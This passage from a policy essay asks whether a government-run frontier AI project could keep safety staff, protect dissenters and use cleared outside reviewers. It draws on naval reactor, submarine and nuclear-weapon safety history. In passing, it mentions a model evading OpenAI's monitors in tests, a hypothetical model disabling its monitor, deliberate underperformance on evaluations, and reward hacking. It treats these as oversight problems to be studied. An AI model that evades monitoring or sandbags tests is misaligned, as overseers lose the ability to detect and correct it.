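SUBSAFE deliberately covers only keeping water out of a submarine and making sure it can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors. Workers must keep signed records of the materials, work and tests for every part that matters to this purpose. If a record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

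The programme also separates three jobs. Programme managers look after cost and schedule. A technical authority writes the safety requirements and decides whether to allow an exception, so a manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a requirement to save time. A safety office audits the work.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The submarine had not been SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested that certification would not have saved it.

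This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because 13 of the 16 losses came before 1945, when submarines were cruder and some were sailing in wartime. The Navy lost three between 1945 and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs and navigation probably explain part of the improvement, but luck is unlikely to explain a fall from about ten expected losses to one.

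SUBSAFE's discipline still slipped. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat standards as goals. Diane Vaughan later described the same drift at NASA. Unlike NASA, the Navy began looking for this drift before anyone had died from it, starting in 1984. It gave the auditors an independent office and made training more vivid, and staff now listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

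### The Columbia board's comparison

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) presented both naval programmes as models for NASA. The Board thought the most important difference was that both programmes had an independent technical authority, which NASA lacked. NASA's shuttle managers controlled the schedule, the engineering and much of the safety work, and could waive requirements more easily.

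The board also found that the Navy made better use of NASA's failures than NASA did. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, partly from Vaughan's book. NASA had no comparable training for its new engineers and future managers. Navy leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed, managers had to find the weaknesses in a plan themselves.

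The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. Many of the Air Force rockets carried secret satellites, so this is further evidence that reviewers can work well on secret programmes. But the Air Force and commercial customers may have used different rockets, which would explain some of the gap.

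The board chose its models because they had succeeded, and it did not look for organizations that had followed the same rules and failed. The Navy's job was also easier in one respect, because by 2003 it had more than 5,500 reactor-years to learn from, while the shuttles had spent about three years in orbit in total.

The two naval programmes are designed differently. SUBSAFE relies on separate offices checking each other, whereas Naval Reactors makes safety everybody's job and leaves the final decision to one admiral. Someone designing an AI project could copy either, but would need to specify which one.

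### One in a million

Nuclear weapons have to explode when a president orders it and never otherwise. From the late 1950s, American designers sealed the nuclear material inside each bomb, which left only switches and similar devices to stop a crash or fire from setting it off. In January 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Reports published by the National Security Archive (2022) confirm that a single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

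On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Before a bomb receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance of an explosion must be no more than one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any accident (Ullrich 2017, *Turning Point*).

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems, soon realised that they could not measure such small risks. They would have needed about three million accidents without an explosion to be 95 percent confident of meeting the second limit. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how they instead burned and crushed components to see how they failed. They were shocked to find that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could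 touch.

The bombs' designers stopped trying to predict every accident and changed the design. They added barriers that would keep stray electricity away from the detonators and open only for a signal unlike anything a fire or a crash could produce. In an accident, parts essential to an explosion would break before the barriers did. The first bombs with all of these features entered service in 1976.

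Older weapons stayed in use without them. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, signed a letter listing seven types of air-delivered weapon that the government should modify or retire. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's safety department, recalled that the response was "mostly delaying actions". His colleagues took their burned circuit boards to Washington, where the display angered some defence officials, who saw it as an attack on their management.

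The officials had some reasons for delay. New weapons would eventually replace the old ones, modifications cost money, and every extra safety device could stop a bomb from working in a war. No American weapon had ever exploded by accident. But 30 accidents without a nuclear explosion would show only that the risk was probably below one in ten per accident, not that it was as low as one in a million.

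The campaign went on until 1990. According to a tribute to the Sandia engineer Bob Peurifoy by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), the military withdrew the last of the weapons he considered unsafe only after more than 5,000 people had been briefed and there had been two high-level scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, Glenn took up the matter, and the Washington Post published the story the next year. By the end of 1990, a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell had backed the engineers, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned one of the worst weapons, a short-range missile, from bombers on peacetime alert.

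Both sides of the argument about state control can use this history. A secret laboratory paid for an independent safety group, which found the faults and invented a remedy that weapon designers still use. People with clearances could also force changes when they had the authority. When a review found that a crew member could tamper with a Polaris missile and launch it, Walske and an official from the Atomic Energy Commission rejected the Navy's first remedy as inadequate, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on a better one.

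But Sandia could only recommend changes to weapons that were already in military hands. Thousands of people with security clearances heard the evidence, yet the missile stayed on the bombers until a senator and a newspaper intervened. Secrecy then made the lesson harder to pass on. Stevens wrote a history of the work and wanted as many weapons specialists as possible to read it, but the Energy Department raised its classification to Secret, even after he had prepared a shorter version.

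### What an AI project could copy

An accountable technical head would be the easiest part to copy. Congress could require relevant expertise, a long term and a reporting line to two departments. Unlike Hastings-Woodhouse's board, this arrangement could work without protection against being fired by the president. But it would depend heavily on the first appointment, because Rickover had three decades to build a culture before anyone replaced him, and an eight-year term would help a reckless director as much as a careful one.

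Congress could also give safety staff the authority to stop work. The Navy made this authority easier to accept by allowing restricted operation as an alternative to a full halt. After the loss of Thresher, submarines without certification could still sail, but not as deep. An AI project could likewise run a model with little computing power and no internet access until its staff had completed the tests. It could also adopt SUBSAFE's rule on records almost unchanged, and require signed evidence of the necessary tests before anyone used a model for a new purpose.

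Navy leaders also share some of the danger. Houston led the sea trials of two new submarines in 2025, and designers and senior managers routinely go along. Seventeen of the people who died on Thresher were civilians. NASA's managers stayed on the ground, and the officials who put off the weapon changes did not have to live near the bombs. An AI catastrophe would endanger a project's director along with everyone else, but the danger would be the same if China caused it, so the director might still see a reason to hurry.

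The Navy's understanding of the hazard is the hardest thing to reproduce for frontier AI. Physicists had worked out how a chain reaction behaves before Rickover started, and his engineers could design reactors that tend to regulate themselves. A sailor can report a small fault because a manual describes what the equipment should do, but nobody can write such a manual for a new frontier model. Naval methods would probably work well for the parts of the work that are better understood, such as guarding the weights and controlling who can use them.

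Sandia's engineers are a closer precedent because they faced accidents they could not predict. They isolated the dangerous parts, and an AI project could try the same with a model. Unlike a burning circuit board, however, a model may actively try to get around the barrier. In tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

An AI project would also have less time to learn from each system. Naval Reactors developed 27 reactor designs in its first 55 years, and each one drew on thousands of reports about the others. AI labs replace their best models within months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one never did.

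## Would safety researchers stay, and could they object?

A new frontier model has no operating manual, so people have to recognise its faults from experience. Most people with that experience work for private labs and can resign. A government that took over a lab could seize its computers and trained models, but it would have to persuade the safety staff to stay. Some would be ineligible because of their nationality, and those who stayed could legally warn fewer people about a danger.

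### Who could get a clearance

With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. A foreigner with a skill the government badly needs can get limited access, but not to Top Secret information.

The labs don't publish the citizenship of their safety staff, so the available figures describe wider groups. Lawfare reports that roughly 70 percent of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields come from abroad. Many foreign-born workers have become citizens. If half of the immigrants on a typical Silicon Valley team had done so, a citizens-only rule would still exclude 35 percent of the team.

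Researchers who are U.S. citizens would still have to pass a security investigation. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, investigators look for loyalty to the United States and for conflicting allegiances to other countries, and some agencies use a polygraph. A naturalised researcher with parents in China could face a difficult investigation. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes two studies that found researchers born and educated in China play major roles in leading American labs.

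The government could relax these rules, as it did during the Second World War. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor in 1942. A British team also worked at Los Alamos, but one of its members, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

Clearances also take time. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a shorter time of 60 days for Top Secret-level investigations, down from 157. That figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time officials take to decide after an investigation, which averages 126 days for contractors. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, so none of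 these averages is very reliable.

A tester hired to examine one model might not get a clearance until the next model is ready. A project with the president's support could probably get its staff cleared faster. The Council estimates that about 80 percent of new workers start after a preliminary decision, though they can't necessarily see secrets at that point. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that automation is also speeding up the checks. Even so, the government's cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

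### Pay, publication and military work

The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Private labs have advertised alignment research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity when he left in 2024. That is about ten years' pay at the top of the federal scale.

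Kokotajlo risked losing all his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Researchers evidently don't decide on money alone. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, former lab employee jhallard writes that a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars or more. They care more about the mission and interesting problems than about money, but they can also afford to leave.

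Government testing institutes have recruited from the labs despite paying less. Britain's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, while advertising its senior technical posts at up to about £145,000. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, joined CAISI's predecessor in 2024. These people chose public service, and their institutes could publish much of their work, whereas a takeover would have to retain whole teams who had not chosen to work for the government.

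Publishing would be harder in a classified project. People with access to the most sensitive secrets sign lifelong secrecy agreements and must let the government review relevant writing before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without this review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. A young safety researcher could spend five years on such a project and have little work they could show another employer.

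Some staff would object to the purpose of the work. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse to let the military use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to turn down all classified military work.

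Signing a letter is much easier than resigning. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and about a dozen reportedly resigned over it. At that rate, a team of 100 would probably lose nobody. However, a takeover would be a bigger change for staff than Maven was, since everyone in the lab would be working for the state. The February letter also included a request for limits on military use, which a government project could in principle accept.

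Safety researchers have left private labs over principle as well. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic that month and continued similar research. If all the labs had merged into one project, he would have had to choose between staying and giving up work on the most capable models. Facing that choice, more researchers might stay in their jobs, but the project would completely lose those who left.

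### Knowledge that leaves with the team

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not put into writing, and sometimes cannot. A government could take a lab's test questions, code, safety rules and old reports, but would have more trouble obtaining the judgement needed to use them.

A model that scores zero on a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have refused the task, failed because a software tool broke, or underperformed on purpose. An experienced tester who reads the records may notice that the model stopped trying at a suspicious point, and know which version of the test to run next. A newcomer with the same code could record the zero without investigating further.

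Alignment researchers also remember which changes to training caused reward hacking, which fixes only hid it, and which promising ideas failed. Labs have little reason to write up every failure. According to jhallard, experiments sometimes work for reasons nobody can explain, and ordinary training runs produce disappointing results that need intricate investigation.

In the essay's thought experiment, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably beginning with senior alignment researchers, who have strong convictions, enough money to quit and the most direct objection to the order. Their colleagues then lose time reorganising and learning to run fragile systems. The nuclear weapons programme is a real case of lost knowledge.

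In the 2000s the US government needed to make more of a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. Congressional auditors reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived and nearly all the experts had retired or left. When engineers recreated the process, the product was faulty. They eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers had not known this, so better records might not have helped.

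AI companies are trying to automate as much research as they can, which may make individual researchers easier to replace. jhallard thinks it is an open question whether this will extend to alignment teams. If it does, the government would have less to fear from resignations, and power inside a lab would shift to a few executives, whom officials can control more easily. Safety staff would then lose much of their influence even if they stayed.

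### What the weapons laboratories suggest

Supporters of a national project can reply that contractors have kept civilian scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for decades. The laboratories pay more than the civil service, have equipment nobody else owns and let staff publish unclassified research. Some of their safety experts have been persistent, including the Sandia engineers who campaigned against unsafe bombs.

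The comparison makes keeping staff on an AI project look easier than it would be, because bomb designers, unlike AI researchers, have no private competitor to join. Even so, Los Alamos lost safety staff when they felt ignored. In 2011 technicians there placed eight plutonium rods dangerously close together for a photograph. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, reported in 2017 that most of the laboratory's specialists in preventing accidental chain reactions left in the two years after the incident, frustrated with its managers. In June 2013 the director halted much of the work in the plutonium building, and some of it did not resume for years.

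Losing those specialists hurt the laboratory because it needed them to show that its operations were safe. If an AI project could train models without its safety team's approval, it could lose the same kind of people and keep training.

### Whom a cleared employee may tell

Staff who stayed would sometimes need to warn people above or outside the project. Their legal protection when they did so would depend on where the government put the project.

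| Who is reporting | Whom they may tell about a classified danger | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | An inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and, in some cases, Congress | Safety warnings must concern a "substantial and specific" danger |
| Employee or contractor of an intelligence agency | The agency's head, an inspector general and, by a set procedure, the intelligence committees | No right to take a retaliation case to court |
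| Contractor elsewhere in government | Officials, managers and members of Congress named in the law, if they may see the information | The law excludes intelligence work |

None of these laws protects someone who gives classified information to a journalist or an outside AI researcher.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets staff report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. This procedure can fail when a complaint threatens powerful people. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The Justice Department said it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, and the acting head of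 national intelligence withheld it from Congress. Congress received it in late September, after the dispute had become public.

Under the Act, an "urgent concern" can be a serious problem in running an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. Officials could easily treat an argument about how fast to develop AI as a policy disagreement.

Contractors who work outside intelligence would rely on a 2013 law that protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that a forecast about AI would qualify, because experts disagree about the risks and nobody can say exactly when or how a disaster would happen. In similar cases involving civil servants, courts have considered how likely the harm is and how soon it could occur, so researchers would be better protected when less time remained to prevent it. A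 researcher who warned that the next model might learn to deceive its overseers would have a weak case, but the case would be much stronger if they reported that the current model had disabled its monitor in 12 of 100 tests and would get internet access on Friday.

Sayidali and colleagues are more positive about the "substantial and specific" wording because it is generous compared with the rules for private employees. Most private employees are protected only if they report something illegal, and many AI dangers are legal. California's SB 53 goes further, but its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal better suited to forecasts, which would protect people who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

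Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it had not left committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would let workers who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of getting a vote.

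A separate bill would strengthen protection against reprisal for federal contractors generally, including when a government employee orders the reprisal. The House debated it on 30 November 2026 but postponed the recorded vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration was considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements for federal staff, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*.

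Public resignations can also influence Congress. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* repeats a report that Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic was a major reason senators from both parties began work on an AI safety bill. Someone leaving a classified project could say they were worried, but secrecy rules would often prevent them from explaining why.

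### A formal way to disagree

Many safety disputes involve no wrongdoing, so whistleblower law is a poor fit for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles such disputes through its Differing Professional Opinions process. An employee submits a technical objection in writing, and a three-person panel reviews it. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and do not manage the employee. A surrogate can present the case so that the employee remains anonymous. After the panel's review, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal.

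Michael Peck, formerly the Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the reactors should shut down until their owner showed they met their licence. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. But the agency had to answer his argument in writing, and the public could eventually read both sides.

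Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI project to copy this process and use its internal auditors as panel members. The process would complement her proposal to let junior staff halt training, because many problems develop too gradually to justify an emergency stop. It would have to cover contractors, as the Energy Department's version does, and work much faster than it did in Peck's case, which took more than a year.

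Dissenters would find it difficult to stay anonymous in a small, compartmentalized team where only two or three people could have seen the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that dissenters at some agencies have suffered retaliation despite rules against it, and that nobody has tested whether whistleblower law protects people who use these channels.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

A government can also silence an expert by withdrawing their security clearance. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee, which opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway. In December 1953 the Commission, now under Lewis Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges against him included his past links with communists and his opposition to the bomb.

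Oppenheimer's hearing in April and May 1954 was badly one-sided. The FBI tapped his conversations with his lawyers, and his lead lawyer, who had no clearance, had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing".

The commissioners upheld the result 4–1 on 29 June, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired. They said they were relying on his associations and character, not punishing him for his opinions. This had some basis, because he had admitted that he lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the Commission had known about the lie for years and kept using his advice. Thomas Murray, who later opposed the Fermi reactor permit, voted against Oppenheimer and went further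 than his colleagues by calling him disloyal.

After losing his security clearance in 1954, Oppenheimer kept his job at the Institute for Advanced Study and could still speak in public, but he could no longer see the secret evidence or advise the officials making decisions. He died in 1967, and in 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 ruling because the process had been unfair.

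An AI researcher could lose access in the same way. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Congress has since banned agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but those appeals stay mostly within the executive branch. They also require a protected disclosure, so someone who had only forecast a danger might not qualify.

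The threat can extend to colleagues. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. He also ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, where Krebs then worked. A contractor running an AI laboratory would have even more to lose, and might discourage its researchers from objecting before any official asked it to.

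## Can cleared outside reviewers replace public scrutiny?

A classified AI project could keep a researcher's warning from the public and still let a few outsiders examine it. In cleared external review, people who are allowed to see secret work, but do not answer to those who run it, check it for problems. The United States has used such reviewers for decades to check nuclear weapons, military equipment and surveillance. They have found problems that the public could not have. But officials have often been free to ignore the reviewers, and since 2025 three of the best-known review bodies have lost most of their members or staff.

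Five tests help to show how much a review body is worth:

1. Can the reviewers see the raw work, including drafts and failed tests, or only what the programme chooses to show them?
2. Do they have the technical skill to find a flaw that the programme's own staff missed?
3. Who appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them?
4. Does anyone in charge have to respond to their findings?
5. Can the public, or at least Congress, learn what they found?

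Passing some of these tests is not enough, as the Atomic Energy Commission's expert advisers found when they questioned the Fermi reactor.

### A safety board with empty seats

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to oversee plants such as Rocky Flats, which the Department of Energy both ran and regulated. Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* describes the law as a watered-down version of a proposal by Senator John Glenn. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the board's legal mission, which is to advise the Energy Secretary in the Secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of these plants. Congress therefore added an adviser but left the department in both roles.

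The secretary must reply publicly to the board's formal recommendations but need not follow them, as Exchange Monitor explains. In October 2009 the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. Although it was not obliged to, the department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory strengthened the building. Outsiders would have struggled to calculate the possible dose without knowing how much plutonium the building held and how workers stored it.

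In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors dealt with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). DNFSB's *Impacts of Department of Energy Order 140.1* (2018) lists four restrictions: the order exempted some employees from cooperating with the board, defined public health and safety narrowly, limited the board's access to facilities, and limited its access to documents written before a final decision. Defense Daily reported that the board's technical director thought the order could put about 70 percent of the weapons facilities off limits.

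Keeping early documents from reviewers may encourage staff to write frankly, but bad news often appears first in those documents. Under this rule, a reviewer might never have seen the Atomic Energy Commission's update to its accident study.

DNFSB (2018) protested in September that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" its ability to do its job. The Department of Energy (2018) replied in December, and eight days later DNFSB (2018) answered that parts of the order still conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. HSToday reports that Congress's auditors at GAO agreed that some of the limits had no basis in law, and that the department replaced the order in June 2020. Concerns about access remained even then, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020). The dispute lasted at least two years, and an AI lab might replace its best model several times in a period that long.

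Congress strengthened the board in December 2019 by guaranteeing it prompt and unfettered access. But the same law stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), so the board now depends on the president and the Senate to replace them in time. They have not always done so. The board lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*, and again in early 2025. Acting chairman Thomas Summers left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member of a board meant to have five, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Her term ends in October 2027, and the board had announced no new members by April 2026.

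The Spokesman-Review reports that after a year without a quorum of three, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations. The secretary then has no recommendations to answer in public. The board lost this power, its main one, without anyone having to fire a member or repeal a law. Its staff can still inspect sites, and Summers gave senior officials the power to require reports from the department. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes continuing work on the Los Alamos plutonium building.

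Vacancies on Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed AI board would hold up training runs, whereas the department can carry on without a full nuclear board.

### Reviewers whom a president dismissed

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and can read their classified records. In June 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Officials said the programme had helped to stop terrorist attacks, but the public could not verify this.

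The board could check the claim about terrorist attacks, which public critics alone could not have disproved. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Three of its five members also concluded that the programme had no proper legal basis and should end. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. However, the board took up the programme only after the leak. It may have been too new to do so earlier, since its chairman had started work the month before the leak.

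In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum. One of the three was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, so the board lost technical skill as well as its political balance. Felten and another dismissed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued and won in a district court, but an appeals court sided with the president. Future members will know that they could be fired for a critical report.

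### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to find out whether weapons work before the Pentagon buys them in large numbers. POGO, a watchdog group, notes that troops had previously received weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing. In 1986 Congress made the office responsible for live-fire tests too, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The director answers to the defence secretary, not to the services that buy the weapons. The office can report a problem but has no legal power to stop a programme, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ.

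In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that its civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office was overseeing 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, a drop GAO attributes to several factors. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office needed more of the secure workspace that cleared reviewers must have to read classified files.

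The office then removed public links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on 30 July 2026, and readers now needed a military access card to see them. Bloomberg reported that the director, Amy Henninger, had ordered the removal, as summarised in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

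That risk is plausible, because an AI system can combine many facts that seem harmless separately. But any rival that wanted the old reports had years to copy them, and on 17 August POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO also points out that the law requires an unclassified report every year, which the Pentagon must post online. The office can put sensitive details in a classified version.

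The office had also kept its reports off the web after the September 2001 attacks. Tom Christie, who ran it then, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking about one report was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". People could still get a printed copy then.

In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation for the removal. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites GAO's warning that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness or survivability. Members of Congress could still read the annual reports, but a smaller office would have less to put in them.

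### Scientists brought in to advise

Some reviewers hold no permanent office that a president could leave vacant. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to examine the safety of nuclear weapons. They had ample expertise and access to secret information. Foster was not an outsider, since he had previously run both the Livermore weapons laboratory and the Pentagon's research.

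The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) shows how much a cleared panel can publish. The panel put its findings on individual weapons in a classified section and published the rest. It disclosed that only 52 percent of American weapons had Sandia's modern protection against accidental detonation. It also reported that if the Trident II submarine missile used an explosive less likely to go off in an accident, it might have to carry seven warheads instead of eight or lose about a tenth of its range.

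The panel found that officials had failed to address serious problems for at least a decade. The military service that used a weapon chaired the groups reviewing its safety, and most members reported to that service, so objecting could damage their careers. The panel proposed red teams whose members had not helped to develop the weapon and could take disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted anyone who said a weapon was safe to have to prove it. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers had instead required proof that launching was unsafe.

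The weapon that caused the most concern, a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, had come off the alert bombers before the panel reported. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1990), the directors of the three weapons laboratories had worried about it for more than a year, and President Bush heard about its problems in January 1990. At first the military only changed how crews handled the missile. On 23 May the directors told senators it should come off the alert bombers, while the Air Force insisted it was safe. *Bombers’ missiles ordered removed* (Stars and Stripes, 1990) reports that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers on 8 June.

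Public testimony evidently achieved more in 16 days than private warnings had in a year. It may only have sped up a decision that was already coming, since an Energy Department official said the government was moving in that direction and a safety study was due in June.

The changes that followed the panel's report are harder to credit to its advice. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, Mello (1995) says the Navy stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with their warheads attached. This followed directly from the panel's concerns. The government also retired many older weapons and took nuclear bombs off aircraft on alert, but the end of the Cold War made both decisions much easier. The government did not redesign the Trident II warhead, a change that would have cost more than $3 billion. Drell himself later opposed such redesigns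 because they might require more nuclear tests.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government since 1960, comes closer to a permanent panel. Its members choose their own successors and do much of their work during the summer, often on secret problems. In 2006 JASON reviewed evidence on how plutonium ages and concluded that the plutonium in most types of warhead would last more than 100 years, which removed one argument for building a new type. Lobsenz reported that JASON then found the laboratories needed more experiments, and more independent review of them, to show without a nuclear test that the new warhead would work. Congress refused to fund the warhead. The Federation of American Scientists notes, however, that a later JASON study left open the possibility of replacing warheads to make them safer.

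JASON depends on the agencies that commission its studies. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency dropped JASON after the group refused members the agency had chosen. The Pentagon ended another contract in 2019, and the nuclear weapons agency had to step in to keep JASON going. Sponsors also influence what the public can read. A JASON study from the 1960s that argued against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam stayed secret for more than 30 years.

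| Reviewers | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Required response | Route to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | Strong in law, restricted in 2018 | Strong staff, one member left | Weak if seats stay empty | Public reply, but only to formal recommendations | Strong |
| Drell panel | Strong | Strong | Good, though one member was a former insider | None | Strong |
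| JASON | Set by the sponsor | Strong | Members choose successors, agencies pay | None | Often depends on the sponsor |
| Privacy board | Strong | Good until 2025 | Weak since the dismissals | None that forces a change | Strong while it has a quorum |
| Pentagon test office | Strong in law, short of secure space | Fewer staff since 2025 | Answers to the defence secretary | None that stops a programme | Restricted since July 2026 |

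These bodies' main strengths are their access and skill. The bodies are much weaker at making officials respond, and the permanent ones are vulnerable to the administration they review. In the phone records and SRAM-A cases, cleared experts supplied the evidence and publicity put pressure on officials to act. This record suggests that a secret AI project would need cleared reviewers, but they would be a poor replacement for public scrutiny.

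### Ten outside teams or two cleared ones

Secrecy also reduces the number of people looking for mistakes. The following illustration uses invented figures to show how much this could matter.

Suppose ten independent outside teams each have a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. All ten would miss it 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so at least one would find it 65 percent of the time. If two cleared teams examined the system instead, each with a 20 percent chance, both would miss the flaw 64 percent of the time (0.8^2), and at least one would find it 36 percent of the time. To match the ten outside teams, each cleared team would need about a 41 percent chance of finding the flaw.

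Better access could provide that improvement. An outside team may have to guess from a model's answers whether it learned to cheat in training, while a cleared team could look up what the training rewarded. If the flaw exists only in a secret model, outsiders testing public models cannot find it, so two cleared teams have a better chance than any number of outsiders.

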